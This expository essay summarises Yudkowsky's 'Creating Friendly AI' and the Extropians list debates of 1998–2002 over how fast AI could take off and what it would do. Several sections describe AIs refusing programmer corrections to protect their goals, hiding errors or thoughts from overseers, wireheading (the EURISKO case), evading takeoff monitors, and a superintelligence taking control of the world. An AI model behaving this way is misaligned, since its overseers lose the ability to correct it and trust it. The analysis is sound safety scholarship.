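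Yudkowsky recommended these assumptions to designers whether or not they were likely to come true, because a design that can handle the hardest case can also handle easier ones, just as a bridge that holds tanks will also hold minivans. He also predicted that an ultrarapid takeoff was the most likely outcome, but his recommendation rests on the stakes and doesn't depend on that prediction. An AI that controls a city's traffic can endanger a few million people, while an AI with its own nanotechnology can endanger everyone. With six billion people alive, a 0.1 percent chance of killing them all means an expected six million deaths, about as bad as the certain loss of a large city. Yudkowsky said he was not a strict utilitarian, but he thought this calculation showed why designers should prepare for unlikely cases.

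The recommendation still depends on how much effort the extra strength takes. Yudkowsky suspected that it would take less than people feared, though he admitted that designers can choose assumptions so severe that nobody can meet them. He doubted that any training would give lasting goals to a program that was stupid enough when it took off. The bridge comparison also leaves out a drawback of planning for a fast takeoff. A designer who assumes that she gets only one attempt will put her effort into theory, but if takeoff is slow, she might have learned more from building small systems and watching them fail.

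### Content, acquisition and structure

Yudkowsky divided the problem into three parts. *Content* is what an AI needs to make a particular decision correctly, *acquisition* is its ability to learn such content, and *structure* is whatever makes it want to learn. He thought acquisition was probably harder than structure. But building any general AI requires solving the problem of learning, so he regarded structure as the only part unique to Friendly AI.

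Yudkowsky adopted a working answer for what the AI's goals should be, which he called volition-based Friendliness. The AI tries to do what people ask, and it avoids causing any pain, death or alteration that they have not chosen. Each person decides whether life is better than death, so the AI doesn't have to decide for everyone.

Yudkowsky spent little time on the details because he was almost certain that programmers would get some of them wrong. He thought it was more important to design an architecture that let the AI find and repair their mistakes. If the architecture was good enough, he thought, a person with no moral theory who answered the AI's questions on gut instinct *might* end up with the same AI as an expert would.

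### One supergoal

Friendliness is the AI's only supergoal, the one thing it values for its own sake. Everything else it pursues is a subgoal, worth only as much as the AI expects it to contribute to Friendliness. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an outcome has a value of 14.81 and an event has an 83 percent chance of leading to it, so the event is worth 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29. If the AI discovers that the event doesn't lead to the outcome, the event loses that value at once.

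Self-improvement gets its value in the same way. A more capable AI can do more good if it remains Friendly, so a Friendly AI has a reason to improve itself and to reject any improvement that would spoil its goals. Its other desires don't conflict with Friendliness because they all derive from it.

Such an AI can learn from failure without anything like pain. Yudkowsky imagined one left alone on a stormy night with a camera, a microphone and the goal of hearing a loud noise. It notices that flashes come before thunder, assigns an 80 percent probability to the idea that flashes cause noise, and flashes its own screen. If the idea were right, a noise would follow 95 times in 100. Out of 100 possible worlds, the AI would therefore hear silence in 4 of the 80 where the idea is right and in all 20 where it is wrong. When it hears silence, the probability drops to 4/24, or 17 percent. A second silence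 lowers it to about 1 percent, and the AI stops flashing its screen.

People had often asked him whether an AI with one supergoal would be too single-minded to be curious, since any one act of curiosity seldom yields anything useful. He answered with the same arithmetic. Suppose the programmers tell the AI, with 98 percent confidence, that curiosity produces a very valuable discovery about once in a thousand tries. One failure is almost no evidence against this claim, and it would take 6,086 failures in a row to lower the AI's confidence in it to 10 percent.

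This arrangement is meant to prevent a *subgoal stomp*, in which an AI pursues a subgoal in a way that defeats the goal it was supposed to serve. For example, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and the AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on it, killing everyone, including the person who asked. Yudkowsky saw two ways this could happen. Programmers might make the proof a supergoal, so that the AI pursues it without regard to why anyone wanted it. Or they might choose the right supergoal but build an AI that doesn't look far enough ahead.

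To deal with the AI's shortsightedness, he proposed quick checks to identify which actions need long thought. Dropping a refrigerator from a third-story window moves a hundred kilograms and cannot be undone, so the AI should examine it more closely than opening a bottle of Coke. The same checks would flag a plan that used up the solar system.

Yudkowsky also expected programmers to see a hundred innocent mistakes before one that damaged the AI's Friendliness, and several dozen obvious failures of Friendliness before one that escaped notice. It is reasonable to expect so much warning if the AI improves slowly under observation, but much less so if, as his design assumed, takeoff happens in hours and people cannot read the AI's thoughts. In the worst case he described, an AI might be clever enough to hide an error from its programmers before it was clever enough to find such errors in its own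 code.

### Programmers' statements as evidence

An AI that is certain of its supergoals has a reason to protect them from its programmers. If it has three and the programmers decide that the third was a mistake, it can expect to fulfill all three by refusing the change but only two by accepting it. It judges the change by its current goals, so it refuses. Yudkowsky listed protecting current goals, along with converting human bodies into computing material, among the *convergent subgoals*, which serve almost any supergoal and therefore appear without anyone designing them.

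Telling the AI to please its programmers doesn't solve the problem. In one of Yudkowsky's imagined conversations, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it prepares to turn the universe into copies of him. When he objects, it decides that its real purpose must be to make him satisfied with its goals, and offers to rewire his brain so that he will be.

His solution was *external reference semantics*. The AI treats Friendliness as something outside itself that it knows only in part. It treats its current goals as a hypothesis about Friendliness, and what the programmers say as evidence for or against it. Suppose a plan has a 90 percent chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 percent chance of being right. The AI then gives the plan an 81 percent chance of being Friendly. Some of the remaining 19 percent comes from doubt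 about the description. The programmers can reduce that doubt, so the AI has a reason to let them correct the description.

The same idea is supposed to prevent *wireheading*, in which a system tampers with its measure of success instead of succeeding. The name refers to running a wire into the brain's pleasure center. Yudkowsky quoted a case that Douglas Lenat reported in 1983 from the program EURISKO. One of its rules added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture, and the rule soon had nearly the highest score possible. Lenat eventually put a small amount of code where the program could not change it. Yudkowsky thought this would work for a young AI but not for one that could rewrite anything in itself.

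*Creating Friendly AI* compares three ways an AI might represent its goal. If the AI seeks whatever it has stored under the label "Friendliness", it can succeed by storing something easier there. If it seeks to make the world fit a fixed description, it gains nothing by changing the label, but it has a reason to resist its programmers' corrections. If it seeks what the description is meant to describe, it gains nothing by tampering and can still learn that the description was wrong.

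How much a programmer's word should count depends on how often programmers are mistaken. Yudkowsky worked through an example with numbers that he admitted pulling out of a hat. They were so favorable to the programmers that a single objection raised the probability that a plan was unFriendly from 10 to 99.9 percent. Milder numbers, invented here for illustration, show more of what is going on. Say the AI thinks a plan has a 20 percent chance of being harmful. It expects the programmers to object to 90 percent of harmful plans and, by mistake, to 5 percent of harmless ones. If they object, the probability of harm becomes

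(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 82 percent,

and the AI should drop the plan. If they had seen the plan and said nothing, the probability would have fallen to about 3 percent. With nervous programmers who object to half of all harmless plans, an objection would raise it only to 31 percent.

For this reason Yudkowsky insisted that programmers be honest with the AI and never exaggerate. If one in five of the statements they call 99 percent certain turns out to be wrong, the AI will learn to read "99 percent" as 80 percent. They cannot restore its trust by vouching for themselves, because dishonest programmers would do that too.

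The illustration also shows a weakness. If the AI grows more confident and starts with only a 0.1 percent probability of harm, the original programmers' objection raises that probability to less than 2 percent, and the AI may well go ahead. The AI accepts correction because it is uncertain, so an AI that is wrongly sure of itself will stop listening when the programmers most need to correct it.

### Learning the reasons behind the rules

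Programmers cannot individually judge every case an AI will meet. Yudkowsky imagined a traffic-control AI whose programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, to send thousands of cars to their destinations at 40 miles an hour. By car 4,145, the AI has started to work out the general rule the programmers have in mind and can guess what they will say. If they then tell it, with a stated confidence of 0.001 percent, that this car should go at 39, it will still favor 40.

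*Shaper/anchor semantics* extends this to morality. A shaper is a cause of someone's moral judgments. If somebody proposed that a Friendly AI should give half weight to requests from people whose last names end in P, most listeners would refuse and appeal to moral equality. Yudkowsky thought that principle rested on a more basic habit of expecting a relevant difference between people before treating them differently. He wanted the AI to learn the principle and the habit along with the judgment. If a programmer then reached a moral conclusion from a good principle and a false belief, the AI could keep the principle, correct the belief and draw a different conclusion.

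An anchor is for judgments that people cannot fully explain. The programmers mark something as wrong and add that they may not know all their reasons. If their stated argument later fails, the AI doesn't immediately drop the judgment. It looks for a better reason, because there may be one that nobody has put into words.

The AI also has to decide whose reasons to use. Yudkowsky wanted it to discard what was peculiar to its programmers and keep what nearly all people share. He imagined adding together the desires of everyone on Earth. Selfish desires would mostly cancel out because each favors a different person, while altruistic ones would reinforce each other. But some widely shared desires are neither selfish nor kind. Many people want wrongdoers to suffer, for instance, and state this as a general principle, so their desires would also reinforce each other.

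Timing was also a problem. Moral philosophy requires high intelligence, and Yudkowsky conceded that an AI might still be almost useless at it when a hard takeoff first became possible.

### An AI that corrects its own design

Yudkowsky proposed *causal validity semantics* for cases where the mistake lies in the AI's architecture rather than in what the programmers taught it. If an AI means to type "friendly" and sees "frq" on the screen, it deletes the q because it didn't intend to type it. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat itself the same way. Its code reflects the programmers' intentions, but also bugs, bad design decisions and perhaps a bit flipped by radiation. The AI would trace its features back to their causes, keep those that express what a clear-thinking programmer would have wanted, and repair the others.

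The source code therefore has no special authority. If a programmer writes a craving for ice cream into it, that should influence the AI no more than if she had typed "I think you should have a craving for ice cream". If the programmers decide that causal validity semantics was a mistake, the AI should understand why and rewrite itself without it.

The AI cannot trace causes back forever. It uses the rule that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause, but the programmers' intentions came from evolution, which started with lifeless chemicals that had no valid purposes to pass on. If the AI applied the rule strictly, it would have to reject all its goals, including any that gave it a reason to follow the rule. Yudkowsky admitted he was "still slightly shaky on this part". He settled for a process he called renormalization, in which the AI uses its whole set of principles to judge each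 one.

Yudkowsky expected the AI to judge itself fairly because it would lack the human tendency to rationalize, and because its deeper principles would not depend on its shallower ones. That might be enough for it to catch an isolated error that conflicts with its other principles, but it would miss an error shared by all of them because it would have no other principles to judge by.

### Safeguards that the AI accepts

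All this depends on the AI's cooperation. An AI that can rewrite itself will sooner or later remove a restraint it sees no reason for, but it will rebuild a feature it understands and values, such as a fast sorting routine that someone has deleted. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to understand and value its safeguards in the same way, so that they would last. He called the necessary agreement between the AI and its programmers *unity of will*.

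He thought an AI would find this easier than a person does. People overrate their own trustworthiness because evolution favored those who did. Retaliation also comes from mechanisms that evolved in certain animals, so it might never occur to a young AI to hit back at an attacker. An AI without these traits could judge itself as it would any other new, untested machine and conclude that it needed checks. A Friendly AI that admits it might go wrong should want the checks that hamper it only slightly but would severely hamper an unFriendly AI.

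An *ethical injunction* is a rule that an AI keeps even when breaking it seems right, because the AI is more likely to be mistaken than to have found a real exception. Yudkowsky's main example forbids the AI to hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. Hiding them might occasionally be justified, for example if the programmers were about to ruin the AI's goals by mistake. But a young AI that thinks it is in that position is more likely to have gone wrong itself. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to outgrow the rule, and suggested that it could do so once it had transhuman intelligence plus a healthy margin for error.

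Injunctions give little direct protection against an AI that has already become unfriendly, since it would not care about them. Yudkowsky thought they would be most useful earlier, when a still friendly AI could help its programmers prepare for a failure in a later version of itself. For example, it could help build a system that recorded its thoughts in readable form on a medium it could not alter. The system would then record any plan to hide things before the AI began hiding them.

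He called the expensive version a flight recorder. It would store every input with exact timing, so that programmers could reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment. A rogue AI would then have to fool any tools people might invent later as well as existing ones. However, checking the entire record would take as much computing as the AI had ever used. He didn't expect the institute to be able to afford one at the start.

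None of these measures shows that an AI can handle a problem its makers never thought of. Yudkowsky had stayed an altruist even as several of his own philosophical systems collapsed, and he wanted evidence that an AI could do the same. He proposed *wisdom tournaments*, in which the AI would solve a problem again under a handicap, such as missing knowledge or deliberate errors in its reasoning. The hardest rounds would give a simulated version of the AI faulty hardware, false moral teaching and "an instinct to kill and destroy".

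If the simulated version fails such a test, the programmers have a hostile AI running on their machine. Yudkowsky wasn't sure how to solve this problem. His best idea was for the real AI to think the simulated version's thoughts in a separate format, watch each one and halt any attempt to break out. A second, much stronger layer of monitoring would back up the first. If the first layer ever failed, he would stop the tournaments, perhaps permanently.

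### Controlled ascent

A hard takeoff might not leave enough time for tournaments and moral education, so the programmers would ask an AI capable of one to wait until they caught up. Yudkowsky called this delay a *controlled ascent*, according to a summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The delay would be most useful for the moral reasoning that he feared an AI might master late. He wanted causal validity semantics to be complete and the AI's shapers to be well understood by the time a hard takeoff was even remotely possible.

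The programmers can ask for a delay only if they know a takeoff has started. One simple alarm counts the improvements the AI makes to itself. If the AI normally makes about 1,000 a day, the system might alert the programmers when a day's count reaches 10,000, halt self-improvement at 50,000, and shut the AI down at 51,000. The last two thresholds are close together because the count should barely rise after a halt, so another 1,000 improvements would mean the halt had failed.

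The time this gives the programmers depends on how fast the count grows. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 takes about 2.3 doublings. If the count doubles every hour, they have two hours and twenty minutes between the alert and the halt. If it doubles every minute, they have little more than two minutes, so the halt has to work without them.

A counter would miss a takeoff that came in a few large steps, because a slightly faster subroutine and a redesign of the whole mind each count as one change. Yudkowsky had guessed that architecture would be a seed AI's last serious bottleneck, and a single change to it could matter more than 50,000 small ones. An AI that had turned against its programmers could also disguise its changes or make them on another machine. The counter is better suited to a cooperative AI that begins to take off by accident overnight.

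### The Transition Guide and the Sysop

Yudkowsky called the superintelligence he hoped for a *Transition Guide*. It would develop nanotechnology and whatever came after it, and use them to bring people safely through the Singularity. In his default scenario, the first AI to pass human level would have, at least potentially, almost absolute physical power over the world. Some people told him that no truly Friendly AI would accept such power. He answered that humans are right to fear the powerful because humans evolved a tendency to abuse power. A mind without that tendency, he argued, could have unlimited power and never use it in a way that anyone objected to.

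The Transition Guide might build a *Sysop* (short for "system operator"), or turn itself into one. A Sysop would run all the matter in human space as an operating system runs a computer. Just as an operating system prevents one program from writing to another's memory, a Sysop would prevent anyone from killing, injuring or altering another person without permission. Any attempt would fail as surely as an attempt to break a law of physics, but people could otherwise do as they liked.

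Yudkowsky thought the Sysop arguably followed from altruism, and he did not write it into the AI's goals. He discussed it as an extreme case, because the more power an AI has, the more depends on its being Friendly. He also wrote that if the Sysop had to start from a human mind, he would volunteer, though he would much prefer to leave a copy of himself behind.

Even in this world, somebody has to define consent. Yudkowsky quoted a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* about a society that makes interference without consent impossible. A citizen who goes mad there can suffer for thousands of years, too damaged to authorize help. Yudkowsky then reprinted the passage with bracketed questions about how the society defined consent and whether citizens could have authorized help in advance. He classed such issues as fine detail, but the answers determine whether the mad citizen can be helped,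 and if a Sysop got them wrong, nobody else would have the power to intervene.

### Yudkowsky's later verdict

Yudkowsky claimed that an AI with this structure and enough content could correctly handle any moral problem that a human could. But he had reached this conclusion only that April and called it "still very tentative". He expected it to be more reliable in a year or two, when people would be building research versions.

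Yudkowsky later judged the design in *Creating Friendly AI* inadequate. In 2004, after breaking with his earlier views, he replaced the book's account of what a Friendly AI should aim at with coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better.

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that once programmers decided to make an AI Friendly, every team would ideally arrive at the same AI. His new understanding of optimization in 2002 undermined this hope, one of the boldest in the book. An AI that corrects itself uses its existing standards to decide what counts as a correction. Two AIs that start with different standards may therefore each improve steadily by their own standards and end up very different, and neither is guaranteed to be good.

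Yudkowsky also changed his mind about mathematical proof. In 2001 he held that any form of thinking whose implementation could be proven correct was too simple to contribute much to intelligence. A few years later he wanted a proof that an AI would keep its goals as it modified itself.

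## Objections on the extropian mailing list, 1998–2002

By the time *Creating Friendly AI* appeared in 2001, Yudkowsky had been arguing about takeoff on the Extropians list for almost three years. In 1998 Robin Hanson collected comments on Vernor Vinge's idea of the Singularity from about a dozen writers and scientists. That September he led a two-week discussion of the comments on the list. Max More, Hanson and later Samantha Atkins doubted that machines would improve as fast as Yudkowsky expected. Eugen Leitl, who became Yudkowsky's most stubborn opponent, thought machines might well improve that fast and kill everyone.

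### More's doubts about the jump

Max More was sure that someone would eventually build an AI as intelligent as a person, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow at once. Vinge had admitted that a dog's mind could not play chess however fast it ran, and More thought speed alone would not overcome the limits of human minds either. A faster human mind would still have a limited imagination, lose its way in long chains of reasoning and have to wait for the results of experiments. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to raise themselves to a higher level. One fast AI could do the work of many researchers, but researchers can already divide up the work. Unless researchers had better ideas about what intelligence is, he expected large improvements to take years, decades or even centuries.

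More also thought that a superintelligence would change the world gradually, even if it appeared suddenly. It would need money, equipment, and the cooperation of people and companies that moved at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize around the machines. He made an exception for a world that already had advanced nanotechnology and robotics, where physical changes could come much faster.

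In *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) called More's doubt about the jump from human-level to superhuman AI the best objection anyone had raised, because it concerned cognitive science and so had an answer. He began listing the properties of a seed AI that would affect the outcome, and the list became "Coding a Transhuman AI", his first paper on how to design one.

He answered that a seed AI could rewrite its own code, whereas people do not wire their own brains. This led him to expect progress to stall at bottlenecks and then jump sharply. He added that by the time the AI equaled a person, it would be a much better programmer than it needed to be to rewrite itself.

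Being able to edit the code removes only one of the obstacles More described. Another is that cognitive scientists don't know which changes to a brain would make it more intelligent, and an AI that could read all of its own code might not know either. Yudkowsky assumed that the AI would be a skilled enough programmer to find such changes. The two men disagreed less about physical change than they seemed to. Yudkowsky expected the AI to be intelligent enough by the end of its rise to develop nanotechnology itself, which would create the conditions of More's exception. They disagreed about how long that would take, and neither had any evidence about it.

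### Hanson's economics

Yudkowsky's infinitely many doublings also required each improvement to take no more thought than the last. Robin Hanson questioned this assumption, arguing that people make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, but each extra year of schooling eventually adds less to their productivity. Average IQ scores rose steadily over the twentieth century without accelerating. Computer tools made chip designers far more capable, but chips didn't improve any faster because they became harder to design.

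Hanson also distinguished a richer economy from a faster-growing one. A machine that thinks better or faster makes some kinds of production cheaper, so output jumps once. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and grows by 3 percent, and AI raises its output to 120. A year later it produces 123.6 units, which is still 3 percent growth. An explosion requires a continuing series of such jumps, each bigger or quicker than the one before. Hanson accepted that larger economies may grow faster, but that effect had existed for thousands of years and was already part of the historical trend.

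Hanson added on the list that economic growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human neurons ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century with little effect on growth. Hal Finney, a programmer, suggested that computers had been too weak to affect growth and would start to do so when their total power passed that of all human brains. Hanson then considered what would happen if total computing power did drive the economy. If computing power kept increasing at its usual rate, output might double every two years, a 32-fold increase in a decade. No economy in history has grown that fast, but governments and firms would still have years to respond.

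Hanson asked Yudkowsky why one isolated program should find a long run of large, easy improvements when whole societies find so few. Yudkowsky answered that every technological aid to intelligence, such as writing or the printing press, had made later advances come much faster. Both inventions took centuries to spread and needed millions of users, so they support Hanson's view of growth as a social process at least as well as they support Yudkowsky's argument. Another member, John Clark, asked what would happen if AI did need a billion small insights but found them astronomically faster. Hanson said he would first need to hear why the rate would rise so much.

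Vinge, whose essay had started the discussion, thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely future, though he hoped for a soft one because it would be much safer. He thought the second most likely future was one with no Singularity, because programmers would never learn to manage very complex systems. He strongly sympathized with Yudkowsky's comments, which presented the Singularity as both good and nearly inevitable, but his sympathy made him cautious because many successful ideologies had made the same two claims, whether or not they were true.

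The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg raised a different doubt in January 2001. Yudkowsky had argued that intelligence works because the real world contains regularities it can exploit. Without them, a good design would give no clue to a better one. Sandberg agreed about the real world but thought the world of algorithms was much more disorderly, so he considered "transcendence in a box" misleading. If he was right, a program that improved itself without outside contact would achieve little. To achieve more, it would have to keep testing its ideas in the world, and slow physical processes would partly determine its pace.

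### Atkins and the "friggin magic"

In May 2001 Yudkowsky told the list that a significant faction regarded the idea of a slow Singularity as silly. Samantha Atkins, who had challenged him about hardware that January, replied that the fast path "assumes a lot of 'friggin magic'". She thought someone would have to build a true AI, make it superintelligent, and also make it wise and Friendly, and that a miscalculation would be catastrophic. She preferred people to augment themselves over time. She thought this would also involve suffering and danger, but humanity might keep its compassion, and no small group would be imposing the change on everyone else.

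Yudkowsky answered that the fast path meant only that an AI above a certain threshold "flashes off to superintelligence in relatively short order". He described the slow path as AI reaching human level and then staying there for fifty years. He called this "screamingly anthropomorphic", meaning that it treats the human level as a natural stopping place for all minds. He didn't see how the dispute was connected to Friendliness.

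Yudkowsky was right that an AI's speed and its goals are separate questions, since a hostile AI could take off as quickly as a kind one. But his description of the slow path left out the views of people who had argued for it. More and Hanson expected machines to keep improving past the human level, only more gradually, and Yudkowsky had allowed in 1998 for a stall of up to ten years. Atkins was also objecting to his whole plan, which needed an AI that was both fast and Friendly. In her next message, she said she didn't believe anyone could achieve both within a decade or two. She granted that he might be right about the speed, but said that even then a slower course would probably be better for humankind.

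None of the three doubters claimed to have ruled out a hard takeoff, and More joked that he would tighten his seatbelt in case he was wrong. With billions of lives at stake, even a small chance of a hard takeoff justifies research on Friendliness, as Yudkowsky argued in *Creating Friendly AI*. But a small chance is a much weaker reason to build a seed AI quickly. If the chance is only 5 percent, then in the other 95 percent of cases haste gives up years that Atkins wanted people to have for studying weaker machines.

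### Leitl and the Blight

In October 2000, Eugen Leitl wrote that the "Hansonians", who held the economists' view of takeoff speed, were very probably wrong. He compared an AI's self-improvement to the first self-copying chemicals, which must have spread through the early oceans like wildfire. His disagreement with Yudkowsky was about what a fast takeoff would produce. In June 2002, in a thread titled "fluffy funny or hungry beaver?", Leitl told him that "any AI seed that manages to go critical is defaulted for Blight".

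The Blight comes from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), in which human researchers open an ancient archive and wake a malevolent superintelligence that destroys civilizations and even other superintelligences, called Powers. Leitl used the name for an AI that ends life on Earth as a side effect of its own growth and then expands through space, ending any life that has not itself spread. Such an AI did not have to be malevolent. An AI "goes critical", like a nuclear reaction, when its self-improvement becomes self-sustaining.

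Leitl thought this was the default because the AI would have to grow through vast, unexplored complexity, and its makers, who were not superintelligent themselves, could not know what path it would take. Yudkowsky replied that at the current level of computing power, anyone clever enough to build a seed AI would probably not get its goals wrong. He imagined a few gifted programmers who understood their design, while Leitl expected someone to breed an AI with evolutionary algorithms, in which case nobody would choose its goals. Yudkowsky agreed that breeding made Friendliness harder. Much of their dispute about the default was therefore about how people would build the first AI.

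Two years earlier, in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, Leitl (2000) had asked how Yudkowsky could guarantee that an AI would obey a set of constraints at every step while its complexity exploded. He also asked how one piece of code could formally predict what another would do in all circumstances, since he thought Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of proof were an obstacle. He wanted evidence that human programmers could write a seed AI without breeding it.

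Yudkowsky said he did not intend to predict the AI's growth or make formal predictions of any kind. He said he could tell a skyscraper from a hut without being able to predict how the skyscraper's molecules would move. He argued that if programmers placed an AI well inside "friendly space", the region of possible minds that count as friendly, puzzles about the region's borders would not matter. He also described evolution as design with the intelligence set to zero, and said that a seed AI that could test millions of intelligent changes had no reason to test millions of random ones.

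Gödel's work is less of a barrier than Leitl suggested. No program can predict the behavior of every possible program, but engineers can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones written to make the proof possible. Yudkowsky's comparison to a skyscraper has a worse flaw, since a skyscraper does not redesign itself. An AI moves through the space of possible minds with every revision, so a good starting point is little evidence of where it will be after a million revisions. Atkins made much the same objection the next day, writing that Yudkowsky had shown neither that friendly space was well defined nor that his AI would stay in it. She also expected parts of the AI, especially its senses, to need evolutionary tuning whether or not Yudkowsky wanted it.

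### Selection inside the machine

Leitl argued from evolution that if an AI copies itself imperfectly and the resources for copies are limited, variants that are better at getting themselves copied will become more common, whatever their designer wanted. He could not see how an AI that started under these conditions, and was still surrounded by them, could ever escape them.

In the thread "Why would AI want to be friendly?", Leitl expected the first AI with self-sustaining improvement to wipe out its rivals and only then to split into many kinds. He expected computers to become scarce at once, because a program can copy itself much faster than anyone can add machines. If a program doubles every minute, for instance, one copy can fill a network of a million machines in 20 minutes, and after that each new copy has to displace an old one.

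J. R. Molloy, another member of the list, suggested that researchers could evolve friendly AIs by breeding them in large numbers, deleting the unfriendly ones and letting the friendly ones reproduce. In reply, Leitl asked whether a dog had ever bitten Molloy. He argued that cooperation evolves between parties who meet repeatedly, recognize each other and benefit from their dealings, and that a superintelligence would gain almost nothing from people. He also didn't see how anyone could supervise a billion AIs that were useful because they were unpredictable.

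Leitl (2000) understood Yudkowsky's plan as a way to keep evolution out. The first AI would rise to the top under carefully arranged conditions and stop anyone else from getting there. He called this state metastable, meaning that it would last only until something disturbed it enough. He warned that for an AI that keeps rewriting itself, "Darwin really really wants to come in through every back door".

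In late 1998 Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently intelligent minds converge on the same objective values and so have nothing to compete over, but he could not keep that argument once he began to doubt that such values existed. He also argued mathematically that harmful programs arising by random error have to be short, because each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. It takes about 10³⁰ attempts to hit on a particular sequence of 100 bits, and doubling the number of attempts adds only one bit. An AI's internal defenses would therefore need to grow only with the logarithm of its computing power. The argument holds for a single random error, but small successes can accumulate through evolution, so the defenses have to catch harmful variants before they accumulate many changes.

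By September 2000 Yudkowsky was asking what supergoal would give an AI a reason to split into competing lineages, since this would serve neither Friendliness nor its own survival. When the writer Damien Broderick joined in, Yudkowsky told him that the distant parts of a superintelligence (SI) could run the same decision procedure and settle tiny differences by compromise or a coin flip. They would resemble the cells of an organism that could not get cancer. He thought an SI could check its copies perfectly if it was willing to use the computing power, and could guard against accidental splitting because "what we can see, an SI can see and prevent".

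His answer works well for copying errors. A program can attach a 256-bit code, calculated from its contents, to every copy, and a random error then has roughly one chance in 10⁷⁷ of going unnoticed. Even 10⁵⁰ copies would almost certainly contain no undetected error. But a self-improving AI also changes itself on purpose, and no such code can show whether a new version has the same goals as the old one. The AI has to judge that itself, and even a rare mistake can spread. Suppose one copy in a billion has slightly different goals that let it multiply 1 percent faster than the rest in each generation. If nothing removes its descendants, they will equal the others in number after about 2,100 generations, or about a day and a half at one generation a minute.

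A designer's intention can therefore survive self-modification as long as the AI prevents such variants or deletes them while they are rare. If they escape and compete, the outcome depends mostly on which variants reproduce best rather than on what the designer intended. This policing also requires the AI to understand everything it inspects. In the 1998 exchange, the two men discussed whether a mind with vastly more computing power could hide a flaw in a design that a lesser Power examined. Yudkowsky guessed that it could not, because the lesser Power would suspect any part it failed to understand, but he admitted he could not prove this.

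Leitl believed that the first AI would eliminate all others, but then no rival could overtake it while it checked itself thoroughly. He replied that to spread far through space, an AI would have to send out clones, each of which would have to stay unchanged and keep out of the others' territory forever. This seemed to him to require many complex assumptions. Several AIs taking off together would be worse, because any that used resources to guard its goals would be competing with others that didn't.

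Atkins was unwilling to believe that superintelligent beings could come up with nothing better than survival of the fittest. If Leitl was right, she wrote, everyone should work to make sure that nobody ever built a superintelligence.

### Slow people and idle computers

Leitl doubted that people could watch over such a system. Molloy had proposed that cyborgs, people with computers built into their bodies, could watch for runaway programs. In a passage that Atkins quoted, Leitl objected that the cyborgs' biological parts would make them too slow and that useful implants might take longer to develop than AI. Atkins thought a person directing several fast software agents would do better than Leitl supposed. But a machine might run a million times faster than a human, and it would then do more than 900 years of thinking while its supervisor slept for eight hours.

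The computers of 2000 were nowhere near that. Leitl doubted that a personal computer had more processing power than a primitive insect. He expected an AI to resemble a scientific simulation, in which a short program works through a large amount of data and most of what matters is in the data. Programmers could write the program but could not type in the data, which would have to come from an evolutionary algorithm or a scan of a living brain. He saw no future in Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter human common sense into a computer by hand. In the passage that Atkins quoted in 2000, Leitl had written that a runaway AI was unlikely within the next decade or two. By 2002 he said that even the hardware, three-dimensional circuits made of molecules, would not arrive before 2040, though he called the date meaningless.

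Leitl thought hardware would improve faster than people learned to program it, so its current weakness did not reassure him. In the thread "Keeping AI at bay", he described a world of fast, well-connected computers running bloated, buggy code that used only a fraction of their power. Whoever first bred a program that could use the rest would release an AI into "a brain the size of a planet, potentially". The danger from this hardware overhang grows each year that hardware improves and software does not.

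### "Hold the horses"

Leitl wanted researchers to "just hold the horses until we're ready". By "ready" he meant less vulnerable, and the best protection he could think of was uploading, or scanning a person's brain and running it as a program. Uploaded people could think at machine speed and would no longer depend on a fragile natural environment. But he believed AI was easier. An upload has to simulate neurons in detail, while a bred AI fits its hardware closely, so the AI would run many times faster on the same machine. He thought AI would probably come first without regulation, and he wanted regulation to ensure that uploading came first instead.

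Leitl would have allowed AI at the level of insects and small mammals but discouraged projects aimed at human-level general intelligence. His model was the regulation of genetic engineering with dangerous pathogens, which needs trained experts, large facilities and special supplies. He thought a big AI project would be just as hard to hide, if only because well-known researchers would suddenly drop out of sight. Michael Roy Ames (2002) called slowing such experiments totally impractical because there were millions of computers worldwide. Leitl was not worried about a few programmers with workstations, because he thought breeding an AI would take absurd amounts of computing power. His reply was reasonable while computers were weak, but he also expected unused computing power to accumulate in everybody's machines, and a rule about large facilities would miss much of it.

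Yudkowsky also thought that slowing down would backfire. He predicted that restrictions would stop nonprofit and university researchers before companies, companies before armies, and democracies before rogue states. He also asked why nobody would have built an AI first if computers became powerful enough to upload millions of people. He repeatedly demanded a concrete scenario. Leitl had once sketched one in a chat where a few uploads would refuse to make themselves more intelligent until they had scanned millions of other people and scattered them across the solar system. Leitl now disowned it as idiotic and said he had no specific scenario.

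In April 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that refusing to accept any risk leads people to reject a certain 20 percent risk in favor of a 1 percent chance of complete safety and a 99 percent chance of a 60 percent risk. Their choice is much worse, with a total risk of 0.99 × 60, or 59.4 percent. But this result depends on the assumed 1 percent chance of success. If *s* is the chance that slowing down succeeds, the risk is (1 − *s*) × 60 percent, which falls below 20 percent once *s* exceeds two-thirds. If a failed attempt at regulation leaves a risk of only 30 percent, *s* only has to exceed one-third. Yudkowsky gave reasons to think regulation would fail, but did not estimate how often.

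Leitl would have objected even to a Friendly AI that worked as intended. He considered absolute enforcement of any rules evil, whoever enforced them, and thought a fixed moral consensus would stop societies from adapting. Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were evil too. He saw no moral difference between making a murder physically impossible and threatening the murderer with prison, except that the threat causes more fear and works less well. He added that his AI would learn how people revise their moral views rather than freeze the views they held at the time. He also regretted bringing up the Sysop, since a Friendly AI need not become one. When Leitl wrote that he trusted no human with a decision on this scale, Yudkowsky replied, "Okay, turn the problem over to a Friendly AI." This did not resolve Leitl's objection, because humans would have to build the AI correctly before anyone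 could trust its decision.

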